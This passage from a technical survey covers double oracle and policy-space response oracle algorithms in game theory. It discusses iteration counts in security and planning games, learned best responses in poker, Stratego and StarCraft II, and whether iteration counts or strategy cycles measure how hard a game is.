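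Wang and colleagues count oracle calls, two per iteration. The next table shows how many of 150 test games with 30 sites passed the test within four iterations:

| Starting set | Games solved |
|---|---|
| 50 plans ranked by the learned model | 88% |
| 50 plans from a hand-written rule | 74% |
| 50 plans from the most similar training game | 50% |
| 50 plans most often useful in training | 49% |
| Small generic set | 0.7% |

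When the program could run for up to eleven iterations, the learned start solved every game, taking 2.1 iterations on average, compared with 3.4 for the hand-written rule. With 40 sites, the learned start averaged 2.2 iterations, the hand-written rule 4.7, and the two sets that reused old plans directly about 7. The generic start needed more than four iterations in 149 of the 150 games with 30 sites, so the learned start took less than half as many iterations as the generic start on average.

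Most of this gain came from giving the model the new game's payoffs. When Wang and colleagues withheld them, the model could learn only which plans are useful in general, and the program had to expand the restricted game about four more times on average.

Part of the reduction comes from starting with more plans. In smaller games with 560 plans per player, the program expanded the restricted game 1.9 times on average when each player started with 10 plans, 0.16 times with 50, and 0.014 times with 100, which is almost a fifth of each player's plans.

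The time saved also depends on how long the oracle takes. CAP-DO's oracle scores every plan on the list, and the largest payoff table would have fewer than 100 million cells, which would fit in an ordinary computer's memory. The model adds 0.12 seconds per game, after about five minutes of preparation for the largest games. Saving two or three iterations would matter much more if each best response were an NP-hard problem that took minutes, but Wang and colleagues did not test such a game.

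### Runs that nobody counts

Horčík and colleagues report averages of 5 to 18 iterations across the types of task, counting only tasks that their program solved. With their best planner, it solved 125 of 190. In 44 of the others, the planner never produced a first plan, so those tasks provide no information about the count. In the remaining 21, the algorithm started but ran out of memory or time. These were probably among the longer runs, since the planner's work grows as the strategies approach equilibrium. In one type of task, which involves processing data on a network of servers, the program solved only 3 of 20, so the average for that type comes from three tasks.

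Jain, Conitzer and Tambe describe a similar gap in the older program's results. On random networks with 200 nodes, the program ran out of memory on 26 of 30 problems and exceeded three hours on two others.

Loose stopping rules lower the counts further. Accepting an error of 1 percent would have shortened the checkpoint run by a third. The route planners accept a gap of 0.1, a tenth of the penalty for an attack on an ordinary road, and do not report exact runs. Some programs stop after a number of iterations that the programmer fixed in advance. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) describes this as a common way to limit running time.

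Researchers also pick problems that suit the method. Černý, Iyengar and Kroer chose the double oracle algorithm because earlier route and patrol games on real maps often had equilibria with few strategies. When the method does badly, researchers tend to replace it. In *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games*, Zhuang, Meng and colleagues (2025) argue that it stops being effective on large road networks because best responses take too long to compute, and they train neural networks without computing best responses.

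Random target values, by contrast, may make iteration counts too high for the real problem. Researchers mostly lack access to the values that real defenders put on their targets, so many test games use random ones. *GUARD* (Krever, Černý and colleagues, 2025) instead builds games from public data, including the movements of collared elephants in Cameroon and the positions of hospitals and power lines in New York. In its zero-sum wildlife games, equilibria mixed roughly 40 to 70 percent as many strategies as in games with random payoffs, and the double oracle algorithm typically converged sooner. The reported counts are still probably too low overall, because unfinished runs and loose tolerances affect nearly all of these studies.

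None of these papers reports that anyone used its program in the field. Jain and colleagues wrote in 2011 that their program needed more work before Mumbai could use it. The 2013 paper describes a successor to it as fast enough for real use, but tests it only on map data. Černý, Iyengar and Kroer developed their model with the US Office of Naval Research and intend it for handheld devices, but they tested it on a server processor. Other game-theoretic programs have been used in practice, and Krever and colleagues mention police patrols at Los Angeles International Airport and the screening of US air passengers as examples.

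## Multi-agent reinforcement learning: policy-space response oracles

The oracles in the security problems were mostly exact search programs, which can prove that no better response exists. StarCraft II and Stratego are too large for exact search, but a program can use *reinforcement learning* to find a good response to a fixed opponent, playing it many times and gradually favouring the moves that led to wins. In 2017 Lanctot and colleagues replaced each oracle with a reinforcement learner and called the method *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO).

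### The loop with learned responses

Each policy in PSRO is a neural network that takes in what a player has observed and returns a probability for each legal move. The algorithm starts each population with one policy that moves at random, then repeats four steps:

1. Simulate games between every pair of opposing policies that have not met yet, and enter the average results in a payoff table.
2. Compute a mixture of each population from this table. The rule for doing so is the *meta-strategy solver*.
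3. For each player, train a new network against the opponent's mixture. Before each training game, the program draws one opponent policy from the mixture, and that policy plays the whole game.
4. Add the new networks to the populations.

If the meta-strategy solver returns an equilibrium of the table, this is the double oracle algorithm with simulated payoffs and learned responses.

Filling in the payoff table can take more games than training the policies. In their Anytime PSRO experiments on Leduc poker, McAleer and colleagues trained each response for 100,000 games and simulated 3,000 games for each pair of policies. Each iteration adds a policy for each player, and so a row and a column to the table. Once each player has 34 policies, filling in the new entries takes more games than training the two new networks. A run that reaches 100 policies per player needs 20 million training games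 and 30 million table games. McAleer and colleagues leave out the table games when they compare methods, which favours PSRO because their own method needs no table.

### What the approximations do to the guarantees

Simulation error is easy to control by playing more games. If wins score 1 and losses −1, the average of 3,000 games has a standard error of at most 0.018. If every entry in the table is within η of its true value, an equilibrium of the estimated table has a NashConv of at most 2η in the true restricted game.

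Errors in the learned responses are harder to deal with. If each response earns within δ of the best possible one, the true NashConv exceeds the measured gap by at most 2δ. But nobody knows δ in a large game, and Timbers and colleagues found in poker tests that it can be large.

If a learned response beats the opponent's mixture by a clear margin, the mixture is exploitable by at least that much. If it doesn't, there may be no better response, or training may have failed to find one. PSRO can therefore stop before reaching an equilibrium, whereas exact double oracle stops only when it has found one.

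The September 2026 study *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* uses one oracle of each kind. The attackers choose among three rule-based behaviours, so a program can check all three and return the best. The defenders follow one fixed rule, and the defence chooses only which parts of the map each defender can see. With two defenders on a 200-node map, the defence has up to $2^{400}$ choices, so a neural network learns to pick one, with at most a million training steps per iteration.

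That algorithm stops when the value of the restricted game has nearly stopped changing and the attackers have no new behaviour to add. The second condition can keep it from stopping too early. In a 12-node example with one attacker, the value began at one expected capture. The network found a way to stop the attacker's first behaviour, but the attacker's oracle added another that still got through, so the value stayed at one. A rule based only on the value would have ended the run there, but the run continued and the value fell to 0.5 and finally to 0.

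No defence can allow fewer than zero captures, so a result with a value of 0 is a true equilibrium however good the training was, provided that the simulated payoffs are accurate. On larger street maps the algorithm lowered the average number of captures from 0.80 to 0.50, from 1.30 to 0.60 and from 1.40 to 0.65, depending on the map and the defenders' rule. In some of those trials the defence didn't improve at all. Sometimes the starting positions had already decided the result, but in other cases it is unclear whether a better defence exists or the network missed it. The study therefore uses the term "empirical equilibrium" for its results.

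An inexact response can also be a better addition than an exact one. McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020) proved in *Pipeline PSRO* that if the population in a symmetric zero-sum game lacks part of an equilibrium's support, at least one of the missing strategies does no worse than draw, on average, against the current restricted equilibrium. The exact best response is usually some other strategy. A learner that accepts any response that doesn't lose could therefore add one of the missing strategies, although the theorem doesn't establish how often this happens. In the bigger-number game, an exact oracle moves up one number at a time, while a learner that stops at the first winning number it finds could jump most of the way to the top. A PSRO run can therefore take more or fewer iterations than an exact run on the same game.

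### Choosing whom to train against

Lanctot and colleagues show that several older methods are versions of PSRO with different meta-strategy solvers. Always picking the newest policy gives iterated best response, in which each policy only has to beat the one before it. Weighting every policy equally gives fictitious play, and using the equilibrium of the restricted game gives double oracle.

The restricted equilibrium may give many policies zero probability. A network trained against it never faces those policies and may play badly against them. Their solvers therefore give each of the $K+1$ policies a probability of at least $\gamma/(K+1)$. On Leduc poker they got the lowest NashConv with $\gamma = 0.4$. With ten policies, this setting makes the learner face each one in at least 4 percent of its games.

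They also measured how well policies play with partners they haven't trained with. In laser tag, two players move through a maze and score by hitting each other with a beam, so the game isn't zero-sum. When networks that had learned only by playing each other were paired with networks from other runs, average scores fell by 34, 63 and 72 percent on three maps. With a parallel form of PSRO, they fell by 5.5, 8.2 and 15 percent.

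On Leduc poker, PSRO improved faster at first than neural fictitious self-play, which trains a network to imitate the average of all past responses, but it levelled off at a higher exploitability. Lanctot and colleagues attribute the higher exploitability to mixing whole policies at the start of the game, which XDO avoids. PSRO still won more than neural fictitious self-play against fixed, imperfect opponents.

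A change of solver can also break the algorithm's convergence, even when best responses are exact. In *rectified PSRO*, each policy trains only against the policies that it beats or draws with. The *Pipeline PSRO* paper gives a counterexample that adds a fourth strategy to rock-paper-scissors, which beats each of the other three by 0.4. Once the population holds Rock, Paper and Scissors, Rock trains against an equal mixture of Rock and Scissors. The best response is Rock again, which earns 0.5 against this mixture, while the fourth strategy earns 0.4. Training Paper and Scissors likewise produces only Paper and Scissors, so the algorithm stops without adding the fourth strategy, which both players should always choose. Ordinary double oracle adds it in the next iteration, because it is the only strategy that wins on average against an equal mixture of the other three.

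Researchers have also used the solver to change the kind of solution the algorithm looks for. In *Beyond Bayesian Nash*, Aggarwal and How (2026) study a team that must capture a flag without knowing where it is. An ordinary equilibrium relies on assumed probabilities for each location, and a deceptive opponent can make those probabilities wrong. Their solver instead limits how much worse the team does than if it had known the location, across all reasonably likely locations.

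### Barrage Stratego and StarCraft II

Training a new network for every iteration takes a long time, and each network has to relearn the basics of the game. In their parallel version, *deep cognitive hierarchies*, Lanctot and colleagues train all the networks at once, each against a mixture of those at lower levels. The programmer sets the number of levels, and so the size of the population, in advance. On the hardest laser tag map, the loss with unfamiliar partners was 25 percent with three levels, 16 percent with five and 15 percent with ten.

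Pipeline PSRO trains several networks at once, each against the equilibrium of the policies below it, and doesn't need a fixed number of levels. When the lowest network stops improving, the program freezes it and starts a new one at the top. The next network up is already partly trained, and its opponents no longer change, as in ordinary PSRO. With exact best responses, Pipeline PSRO gives the same guarantee as double oracle. With three networks training in parallel on Leduc poker, it reached an exploitability of 0.4 almost twice as fast as a version in which all the networks trained against the same mixture.

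McAleer and colleagues then ran it on Barrage Stratego, a short form of Stratego with eight pieces per side on a 10 × 10 board. Neither player can see the ranks of the opponent's pieces, and the game tree has roughly $10^{50}$ positions. After 820,000 games, the population's equilibrium mixture beat the four existing programs in 81, 70, 69 and 65 percent of games, though none of those programs could beat intermediate human players. Each newly trained response also won less against the mixture than earlier ones had. This suggests that exploitability was falling, but the same trend would appear if the learners were having more trouble finding weaknesses. McAleer and colleagues measure progress in games played and don't report the final number of policies.

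DeepMind's AlphaStar used a related scheme for StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and see only part of the map. Vinyals and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2019. They first trained networks to imitate human players, then trained twelve in parallel for 44 days in a "league". By the end, the league held nearly 900 policies, most of which were frozen copies from earlier in training. The final agents ranked above 99.8 percent of active players on the game's official ladder.

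The league differs from double oracle in whom each network trains against and when a policy joins the population. Its three main agents played about a third of their games against the latest main agents and most of the rest against frozen copies, more often those they had trouble beating. None of the three trained against a restricted equilibrium. The other nine networks, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses, some in the main agents and some in the whole league. An exploiter joined the population when it won more than 70 percent of its games against its targets or when its time ran out. The main agents were never restarted, and the program added a frozen copy of each every two billion steps, whether or not it had improved.

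The count of nearly 900 policies therefore reflects how long the league ran and how often it saved copies. The three-agent equilibrium that Dinh and colleagues found in AlphaStar's payoff table likewise describes the saved agents, not StarCraft II. McAleer and colleagues also point out that the league's method is not guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium.

### When exploitability rises

The small game with strategies a, b and c showed that double oracle's exploitability can rise between iterations, because the restricted equilibrium ignores strategies outside the populations. In a nine-strategy version of the same game, McAleer and colleagues found that exploitability rose in every iteration except the last. An exact run that continues to the end still reaches an equilibrium, but programmers usually stop PSRO early on large games, so the final mixture can be worse than the first. In a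 game where players choose positions on a hilly landscape, PSRO needed about five million training games to get back to the exploitability of its random starting policies.

*Population exploitability*, the measure that Zhang and colleagues use to select new strategies, separates the quality of the policies from the quality of the mixture, because it considers only the best mixture of each population:

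$$\mathrm{PE}(X,Y) \;=\; \min_{p \text{ on } X,\; q \text{ on } Y} \text{exploitability}(p,q).$$

Adding a policy cannot raise the population exploitability, because the old mixtures are still available. In the three-strategy example, when both players have a and b, the least exploitable mixture plays a two thirds of the time and b one third. An opponent can gain 2/3 by playing either b or c, so the NashConv is 4/3 and the population exploitability, averaged over the players, is 2/3. The restricted equilibrium plays only b and has an average exploitability of 2.

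Anytime double oracle finds this best mixture exactly. Anytime PSRO approximates it by training an opponent and adjusting the mixture at the same time. The opponent learns to beat the current mixture, and the mixture shifts towards the policies that do best against the opponent. In the neural-network experiments, the mixture changed after every tenth training update.

The proof that exploitability never rises no longer applies, because the opponent is only partly trained, but in practice exploitability rarely rose. When neural networks supplied the responses, Anytime PSRO did about as well as PSRO on Leduc poker. It did better than PSRO on 13-card Goofspiel and on the hilly landscape. With a simpler learner that stores one entry per position, Anytime PSRO beat PSRO on Leduc but remained far more exploitable than CFR would have been. The method can also get stuck if the learner keeps returning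 policies the player already has.

### Adding randomised policies

Anytime PSRO still adds only responses that are close to deterministic, so it may need a large population in games where good play is highly random. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Play PSRO*, illustrate this with a six-strategy version of rock-paper-scissors. The strategies form a circle in which each beats the one before it, loses to the one after it and draws with the others. They state that any method that adds only pure best responses must collect all six, but a run can sometimes stop with five, because playing every second strategy with probability 1/3 is already an equilibrium. The claim holds for circles with an odd number of strategies, where the only equilibrium mixes all of them equally.

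A single randomised policy that plays this mixture would solve the game at once, and Self-Play PSRO tries to approximate such a policy. During each iteration, the opponent's learner trains against a player's mixture, as in Anytime PSRO, while a new policy for that player trains against the opponent's learner. In rock-paper-scissors, the new policy might move from Rock to Paper to Scissors as its opponent adapts, and its average over time would be close to one third of each. At the end of the iteration, the algorithm adds this average to the population, along with an ordinary best response. The new policy learns from games that the other policies play anyway, so it needs more computation but no extra games.

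Most of the benefit depends on the opponent changing during training. When McAleer and colleagues trained the opponent against a fixed mixture instead, the new policy settled on a single pure strategy, and so did its average. With a changing opponent, Self-Play PSRO was less exploitable than PSRO and Anytime PSRO on Leduc poker from the first iteration. It was also less exploitable on small versions of Battleship and Goofspiel and on repeated rock-paper-scissors. But its exploitability tended to level off higher than Anytime PSRO's, so McAleer and colleagues switch to Anytime PSRO partway through a run. They have no principled rule for when to switch.

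A single neural network that randomises its moves can represent a mixture of an enormous number of pure strategies, so the number of iterations is no longer tied to the size of the support. A run that ends with ten networks per player therefore doesn't show that ten pure strategies are enough.

### Choosing additions by their effect on the population

Zhang and colleagues' Global PSRO picks new policies by how much they lower population exploitability. Training a separate network for each candidate would take too long, so one network takes the opponent's mixture as an extra input and produces all the candidate responses. A second network estimates what the population exploitability would be after adding each candidate.

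Zhang and colleagues compared methods at equal numbers of training steps on Goofspiel with 13 cards. The table gives the estimated population exploitability, averaged over four runs:

| Method | After 19.2 million steps | After 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.046 |
| PSRO with the restricted equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.193 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.191 |
| PSRO with equal weights | 0.500 | 0.230 |
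| NeuPL with the AlphaRank solver | 0.244 | 0.132 |

NeuPL stores the whole population in one network, so new policies can reuse what earlier ones learned. AlphaRank is a meta-strategy solver that ranks policies with a model of evolution. NeuPL with AlphaRank was ahead early on, but Global PSRO's final exploitability was about a third of that combination's and a quarter of ordinary PSRO's.

These figures are noisy. True population exploitability cannot rise as a population grows, yet the estimate for Global PSRO rose from 0.056 at 76.8 million steps to 0.084 at 96 million, and the estimate for equal weights rose from 0.200 to 0.254 over another interval. The final difference between Global PSRO and ordinary PSRO, 0.147, is well above errors of that size. Global PSRO also did better on Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, where exact calculation is practical. On Kuhn poker, PSRO with the restricted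 equilibrium did slightly better. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the game's small size, which means the restricted game soon resembles the full one.

They also tested which parts of the method matter. Performance fell the most when they selected among the candidates at random or trained a response only to the restricted equilibrium. Replacing the estimates with exact values helped only a little.

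### Making each response need fewer games

Ordinary PSRO trains each player's response in separate games. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (February 2026), Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek instead have all the players play their current mixtures against each other once, record the games, and train every player's new response on those same games. This saves the most time when there are many players or when each simulated game is slow.

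The recording contains only moves that the current policies make. If both populations hold only Rock, every recorded game is Rock against Rock, and nothing in it shows that Paper would win. The best response is often a move missing from the recording. Bighashdel and colleagues tried three remedies. The first lets the new policy depart from the current mixture only where the recording has enough examples. The second adds deliberate deviations while the games are recorded. The third alternates between shared recordings and ordinary separate training.

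The Leduc poker experiments compared the lowest NashConv that each method reached within 100 iterations. Ordinary PSRO was accurate but used the most training games. Adding targeted deviations gave the best balance of accuracy and games used, and alternating with ordinary training came close to PSRO's accuracy with far fewer games. All the methods had the same number of iterations, so the savings came from using fewer games per iteration.

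*Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) replaces neural network policies with human-readable code written by large language models. As with neural networks, a model's failure to find a better policy doesn't prove that none exists.

### Comparison with plain policy gradients

Most PSRO papers compare one version of PSRO with another. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a much simpler approach does as well. A *policy gradient* method trains a single network against itself, raising the probability of moves that earned more than expected. The versions tested also reward the network for staying somewhat random and limit how much it can change at each update. Many researchers had believed these methods fail in games with hidden information, because the network keeps learning to beat its own last strategy and goes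 in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that compute exact exploitability for five games with between 6 million and 27 million information states. The games are Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player, and versions of tic-tac-toe and 3 × 3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. They trained three policy gradient methods and four game-theoretic ones, including the original PSRO. They tried 50 random settings of each method on each game, then ran the five best settings ten more times, for 7,000 runs in total. None of the game-theoretic methods did better than the policy gradient methods, and PSRO was mostly far behind.

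PSRO succeeded only on one version of Hex, where some runs found an exact equilibrium and others with the same settings did not. The first player can always force a win in that game, so an equilibrium needs only one pure strategy per player. The other three board games have no pure-strategy equilibrium. They involve no chance, so such an equilibrium would give each game the value of a win, a loss or a draw, but their values are about 0.38, 0.55 and 0.67. PSRO did poorly on all three, which fits the idea that it performs worse when it must collect and mix many policies, although four games are too few to establish this.

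The test was also short for PSRO, at 10 million steps per run. *Self-Play PSRO* used 750,000 steps for each response on a smaller form of Liar's Dice, and at that rate 10 million steps would be enough for only 13 responses. In the Goofspiel experiments, PSRO's population exploitability was still 0.579 after 19.2 million steps and fell by two thirds over the next 134 million. Rudolph and colleagues say that all the methods probably continue to improve after 10 million steps, and that newer versions of PSRO might do better. They also argue that Leduc poker is a poor guide to large games, because doing well at it requires learning precise probabilities for a few recurring situations.

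### What one iteration contains

In these experiments the researchers decide how long each response trains:

| Algorithm and game | When training of one policy ends |
|---|---|
| Anytime PSRO, Leduc poker | after 100,000 games |
| Anytime PSRO, 13-card Goofspiel | after 1.5 million steps |
| Self-Play PSRO, Liar's Dice | after 750,000 steps |
| Self-Play PSRO, repeated rock-paper-scissors | after 300,000 steps |
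| Capture the flag | after 1 million steps, or earlier if the average reward is high enough |
| Pipeline PSRO, Barrage Stratego | when improvement stays below a threshold for a set time |
| AlphaStar's main agents | never, but the program saves a copy every 2 billion steps |

The length of an iteration is often tuned. For their experiments without neural networks, McAleer and colleagues tried several numbers of games per iteration for Self-Play PSRO on Leduc poker. They chose 799,800, which gave the lowest exploitability after 35 iterations, and used it for all the other games. With a different number of games per iteration, the same algorithm would take a different number of iterations to reach a given exploitability on Leduc poker.

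More training per response can increase or decrease the number of iterations in a run. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with Rock and their learners play too few games to find Paper, each returns Rock and the run stops after one iteration with a strategy that loses every round to Paper. With enough training, the run takes three iterations and finds the equilibrium. In a larger game, better responses may instead let the algorithm reach the same exploitability with fewer policies. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues plot their results against total training steps and give every training run the same number of steps.

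## Does the iteration count measure a game's difficulty?

In *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games*, Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) used the double oracle algorithm's iteration count to estimate how much computation a game requires. They generated payoff tables with ten strategies and ran the algorithm on each table from ten random starts. On *transitive* tables, where the strategies can be ranked so that each one beats all those below it, the algorithm always took the same small number of iterations. When one strategy broke the ranking and created cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors, the algorithm took more iterations because the equilibrium then mixes more strategies.

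Omidshafiei and colleagues also compared the iteration count with other measures on a large collection of games. The count tended to rise with the number of three-strategy cycles and with how evenly the AlphaRank method spreads its weight over the strategies. But they say they aren't proposing any particular definition of computational complexity for classifying games.

### The case for the count

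Strategies that no sensible player would use need not affect the iteration count. With a thousand such strategies added to rock-paper-scissors, double oracle still took three iterations from (Rock, Rock). Adding a copy of Rock doesn't change that run either, although it raises the number of three-strategy cycles from one to two.

The count also doesn't depend on how we write down the rules, because the algorithm behaves identically on games with the same normal form. The bigger-number game with $2^{30}$ numbers has the same count whether we describe it with 88 states or a table of $2^{60}$ cells.

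Researchers can find the iteration count for games too large to list, if they can compute best responses. The longest route-planning run ended after 140 iterations, although the attacker had about $10^{28}$ options. An exact run also gives an upper limit on how many strategies an equilibrium needs. Counting cycles, by contrast, requires the whole payoff table. Tic-tac-toe has roughly $10^{567}$ pure strategies that behave differently, so Omidshafiei and colleagues had to sample programs of varying strength and count the cycles among those.

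To compare games of different sizes, they divided the count by the number of strategies. This makes the result depend on useless strategies again. The run from (Rock, Rock) scores 3/3 = 1 in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, 0.75 with the extra copy of Rock, and about 0.003 with the thousand useless strategies.

### Easy games with long runs

Zhang and Sandholm's zero-sum tree of $k$ separate games is easy to solve one small game at a time. But with $k = 30$, the double oracle algorithm takes more than 500 million iterations if the starting strategies and tie-breaking are unfavourable.

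The bigger-number game has long runs even without unfavourable ties. It is also perfectly transitive, since a higher number always beats a lower one. In the transitive tables that Omidshafiei and colleagues generated, the payoff rises with the difference in strength, so the strongest strategy is a best response to everything and a run that starts elsewhere ends at iteration 2. In the bigger-number game, winning by exactly one doubles the payoff, so the run from (0, 0) climbs one number at a time. Any measure based only on which strategy beats which would be the same for both games.

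One could instead define a game's difficulty as the *minimum* count over all starting strategies and ways of breaking ties. The bigger-number game would score 1, because a run ends immediately if both players start at the top number. The tree would score 3 for any $k$ above 1. Both players must collect both bits for matching pennies, and only the losing player has a reason to switch, so they collect their second bits in separate iterations.

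This minimum understates a game's difficulty. It is 1 for chess, Go and tic-tac-toe, because every finite game in which players move in turn and see everything has an equilibrium in pure strategies. Finding the one-iteration run for chess would require already knowing perfect play. In games that require mixing, the minimum is at least the support size and can be close to it.

Allowing the meta-strategy solver to vary as well can lower the count in other games. Zhang and colleagues write that the worst-case behaviour they prove is "not inherent to the games themselves", but their faster solver needs the payoffs of the full game. With the start fixed at (0, 0), the bigger-number game still takes many iterations whichever solver is used. The lowest count over all solvers from a fixed start measures a property of the game, the number of best-response steps between that start and an equilibrium.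 Computing it in general would mean searching through all possible sequences of mixtures.

### Hard games with short runs

A game can also be hard to solve when the iteration count is small. Suppose McMahan's opponent has only one place to put a sensor, but the robot has faulty instruments and isn't sure of its own position. Double oracle then needs at most two iterations, one to find the robot's best plan and one to confirm it. But planning with partial observation is PSPACE-complete, so computing that plan may be intractable.

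Measuring total computation instead would give such a game a high score, but the result would depend on the program. A newer program cut the time for the four-checkpoint Mumbai problem from hours to seconds, although the game hadn't changed. The fastest possible program could be the standard, but for most problems nobody knows what that is.

The count is easier to defend as a measure of how much harder the game is than the planning problem each player faces when the opponent's strategy is fixed. The faulty robot's planning problem is hard, but by this measure the game adds almost no difficulty. A count of 140 means that finding an approximate equilibrium took 140 rounds of planning for each side. The comparison is still rough, because later best responses can take longer to compute than earlier ones, as they did in Horčík and colleagues' planning tasks.

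### One game, many counts

The bigger-number game with eight numbers can take one iteration or eight, depending on the starting numbers. The start can also matter in small, ordinary games, such as McAleer and colleagues' pair of rock-paper-scissors games, where different random starts gave the second player different final populations.

Omidshafiei and colleagues dealt with this by averaging over random starts. The average is easy to estimate, but it depends on how many copies of each strategy the table contains. Suppose we add 992 copies of the number 7 to the eight-number game. About 98.6 percent of random starts then give both players a 7, and the run ends after one iteration. If we add 992 copies of 0 instead, about 98.6 percent of starts give both players a 0, and the run takes eight iterations. The average count is close to 1 in the first table and close to 8 in the second, even though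 the players have the same distinct strategies in both.

Copies like these occur naturally in sequential games. Two complete plans have the same payoffs if they differ only at information states that their own earlier moves make unreachable. A programmer can merge identical plans in a small game. But plans that differ only in very rare situations are nearly identical, and to merge them the programmer must decide how similar two plans have to be to count as the same.

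Another option is to fix one protocol for everyone, such as starting with the first strategy on each player's list and breaking ties in favour of the earliest. This makes runs repeatable, but the count depends on the order of the list. In the weak bigger-number game, a run from (0, 0) takes $n$ iterations if the list is in ascending order and two if it is in descending order. A fixed protocol is useful for comparing different sizes of the same game, where the lists follow the same order, but less useful for comparing different games, such as poker and Blotto.

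### What counts as one strategy

If both players in rock-paper-scissors start with a policy that picks each throw with probability 1/3, they are already at an equilibrium, and the run ends at iteration 1 instead of 3. PSRO usually starts with random policies like these. In the thirty-round guess-the-string game, starting both players with coin-tossing policies cuts an exact run from over a billion iterations to one.

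Allowing only pure strategies would remove this ambiguity, but it would exclude most PSRO runs, since neural networks usually randomise. It would also make games with many separate random choices look harder than they are. *XDO* extends its pair of rock-paper-scissors games to any number of them, with the first player choosing which one to play. With ten games, the second player has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ pure strategies, although a player who can solve one rock-paper-scissors game can solve all ten. Mixing at each information state, as XDO does, avoids this growth.

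For large games, a "strategy" is often a whole trained program. Omidshafiei and colleagues analysed seven versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and found a ranking with one dominant version and no cycles. When they sampled a wide range of search programs for Go on a 3 × 3 board, they found strong cycles. The two sets of programs differ in purpose as well as board size. They point out that the AlphaGo versions were the products of training for strength, so a table of their results reflects the training more than Go itself. An iteration count from such a table also reflects the training more than the game.

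### How close is close enough

Changing the tolerance ε can reverse which of two games takes more iterations. With ε = 0, the guess-the-string game with 1,024 strings takes at least 1,024 iterations, and the bigger-number game with 100 numbers, starting from (0, 0), takes 100. With ε = 0.1, the string game can stop after 39 iterations if ties go to strings already added, while the number game still takes 100.

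Reporting the count at several tolerances would reveal such reversals, but it would not give a single number to rank games by. The payoffs also need a common scale, and dividing them all by the largest can distort the count. Suppose the bigger-number game had an extra strategy called Bust, which loses 1,000 points to every number and draws with itself. No oracle would ever return Bust, but dividing the payoffs by 1,000 would reduce the gap at (0, 0) from 4 to 0.004, so a run with ε = 0.1 would stop at iteration 1.

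### Cycles and skill

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, approach difficulty through the cycles among strategies. They argue that the games people enjoy let players improve, so strategies differ in overall strength, and offer several styles of play at each level, which can beat one another in cycles. They expect most cycles among strategies of middling strength, with few among the very best or the very worst, which lose to almost everything. If height represents strength and width the number of strategies in cycles, the game looks like a spinning top.

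They measure this shape with *Nash clustering*, which finds an equilibrium of the payoff table, puts its support into the first cluster, removes those strategies and repeats with the rest. In rock-paper-scissors with the useless strategy Dud, the first cluster is Rock, Paper and Scissors, and the second is Dud. The bigger-number game with eight numbers has eight clusters of one number each, so its shape is equally narrow at every level. When a table has several equilibria, they choose the one that spreads its probabilities most evenly. This makes the clusters unique but can make the upper ones wider than necessary.

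They also prove that long cycles exist in many real games. In the proof, each pure strategy has an identifying number, and players use their early moves to exchange these numbers in code. They then play to a result fixed in advance for that pair of strategies. If each player can send $n$ bits while either side can still win, the game contains strategies that realise any pattern of wins, draws and losses among $2^n$ strategies. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for any pattern among 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies.

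These strategies deliberately lose to some opponents, and Czarnecki and colleagues concede that people are unlikely to play them. The theorem therefore doesn't establish the spinning-top shape, so they rely on experiments for that. They studied nine games, including Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, small boards of Go and Hex, and StarCraft II. For each board game, they sampled about 1,000 programs by varying search depth, random seed and whether the program tried to win or lose. All nine games showed the shape, but Colonel Blotto didn't. Its clusters kept growing towards the top, because good play there requires mixing over every ordering of the battlefields.

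The width matters to a learner with limited memory. Suppose the strategies fall into layers, with every strategy in a higher layer beating every strategy in a lower one. The learner stores a fixed number of opponents and repeatedly replaces one of them with a new strategy that beats them all. Such a learner can cycle within a layer. If it can store as many strategies as the layer contains, it must eventually move up, because each new strategy from the same layer has to beat every stored one, and the layer runs out of such strategies.

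In the experiments, the learner started with a group of the weakest strategies in the table. At each step, it replaced the oldest strategy in the group with the weakest one that beat the group on average. The learner got stuck in cycles when the group was small, but above a critical group size it reached the strongest strategy in almost all of the real games. A group of one was enough in a transitive game, while no group size was enough in the fully cyclic disc game.

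These results are more about forgetting than about how many iterations a run takes. The double oracle algorithm never discards a strategy, so it can't cycle forever, and an exact best response can skip the middle of the spinning top. In the bigger-number game, remembering one opponent is enough for steady progress, but the learner still climbs one number at a time. Czarnecki and colleagues also note that there is no simple way to find the width of the largest layer without going through the whole game tree, and anyone who could go through the whole tree could solve the game directly.

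### Do human games have this shape?

Search programs may play differently from people of the same strength, so Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the spinning-top shape in human play. They built payoff tables from the results and player ratings of over one billion games on two online chess sites. Nash clusters and three-strategy cycles were both largest at ratings of about 1300 to 1700, and smaller above and below. Most players also have ratings in that range, which Sanjaya and colleagues take as a sign that cycles make it harder to improve, but the overlap alone doesn't show that one causes the other. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape in human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

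*On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022), which shares two authors with the spinning-top paper, later found less evidence of cycles with a different method. It splits a table of winning probabilities into components, each either fully transitive or fully cyclic, and classifies the game by its largest component. The chess data covered 4.7 million games between players rated above 2200, and among pairs of players who had met more than 80 times, the largest component was transitive. StarCraft II was less clearly transitive, even with more than 200 games per pair, but the paper describes both games as transitive on the human data.

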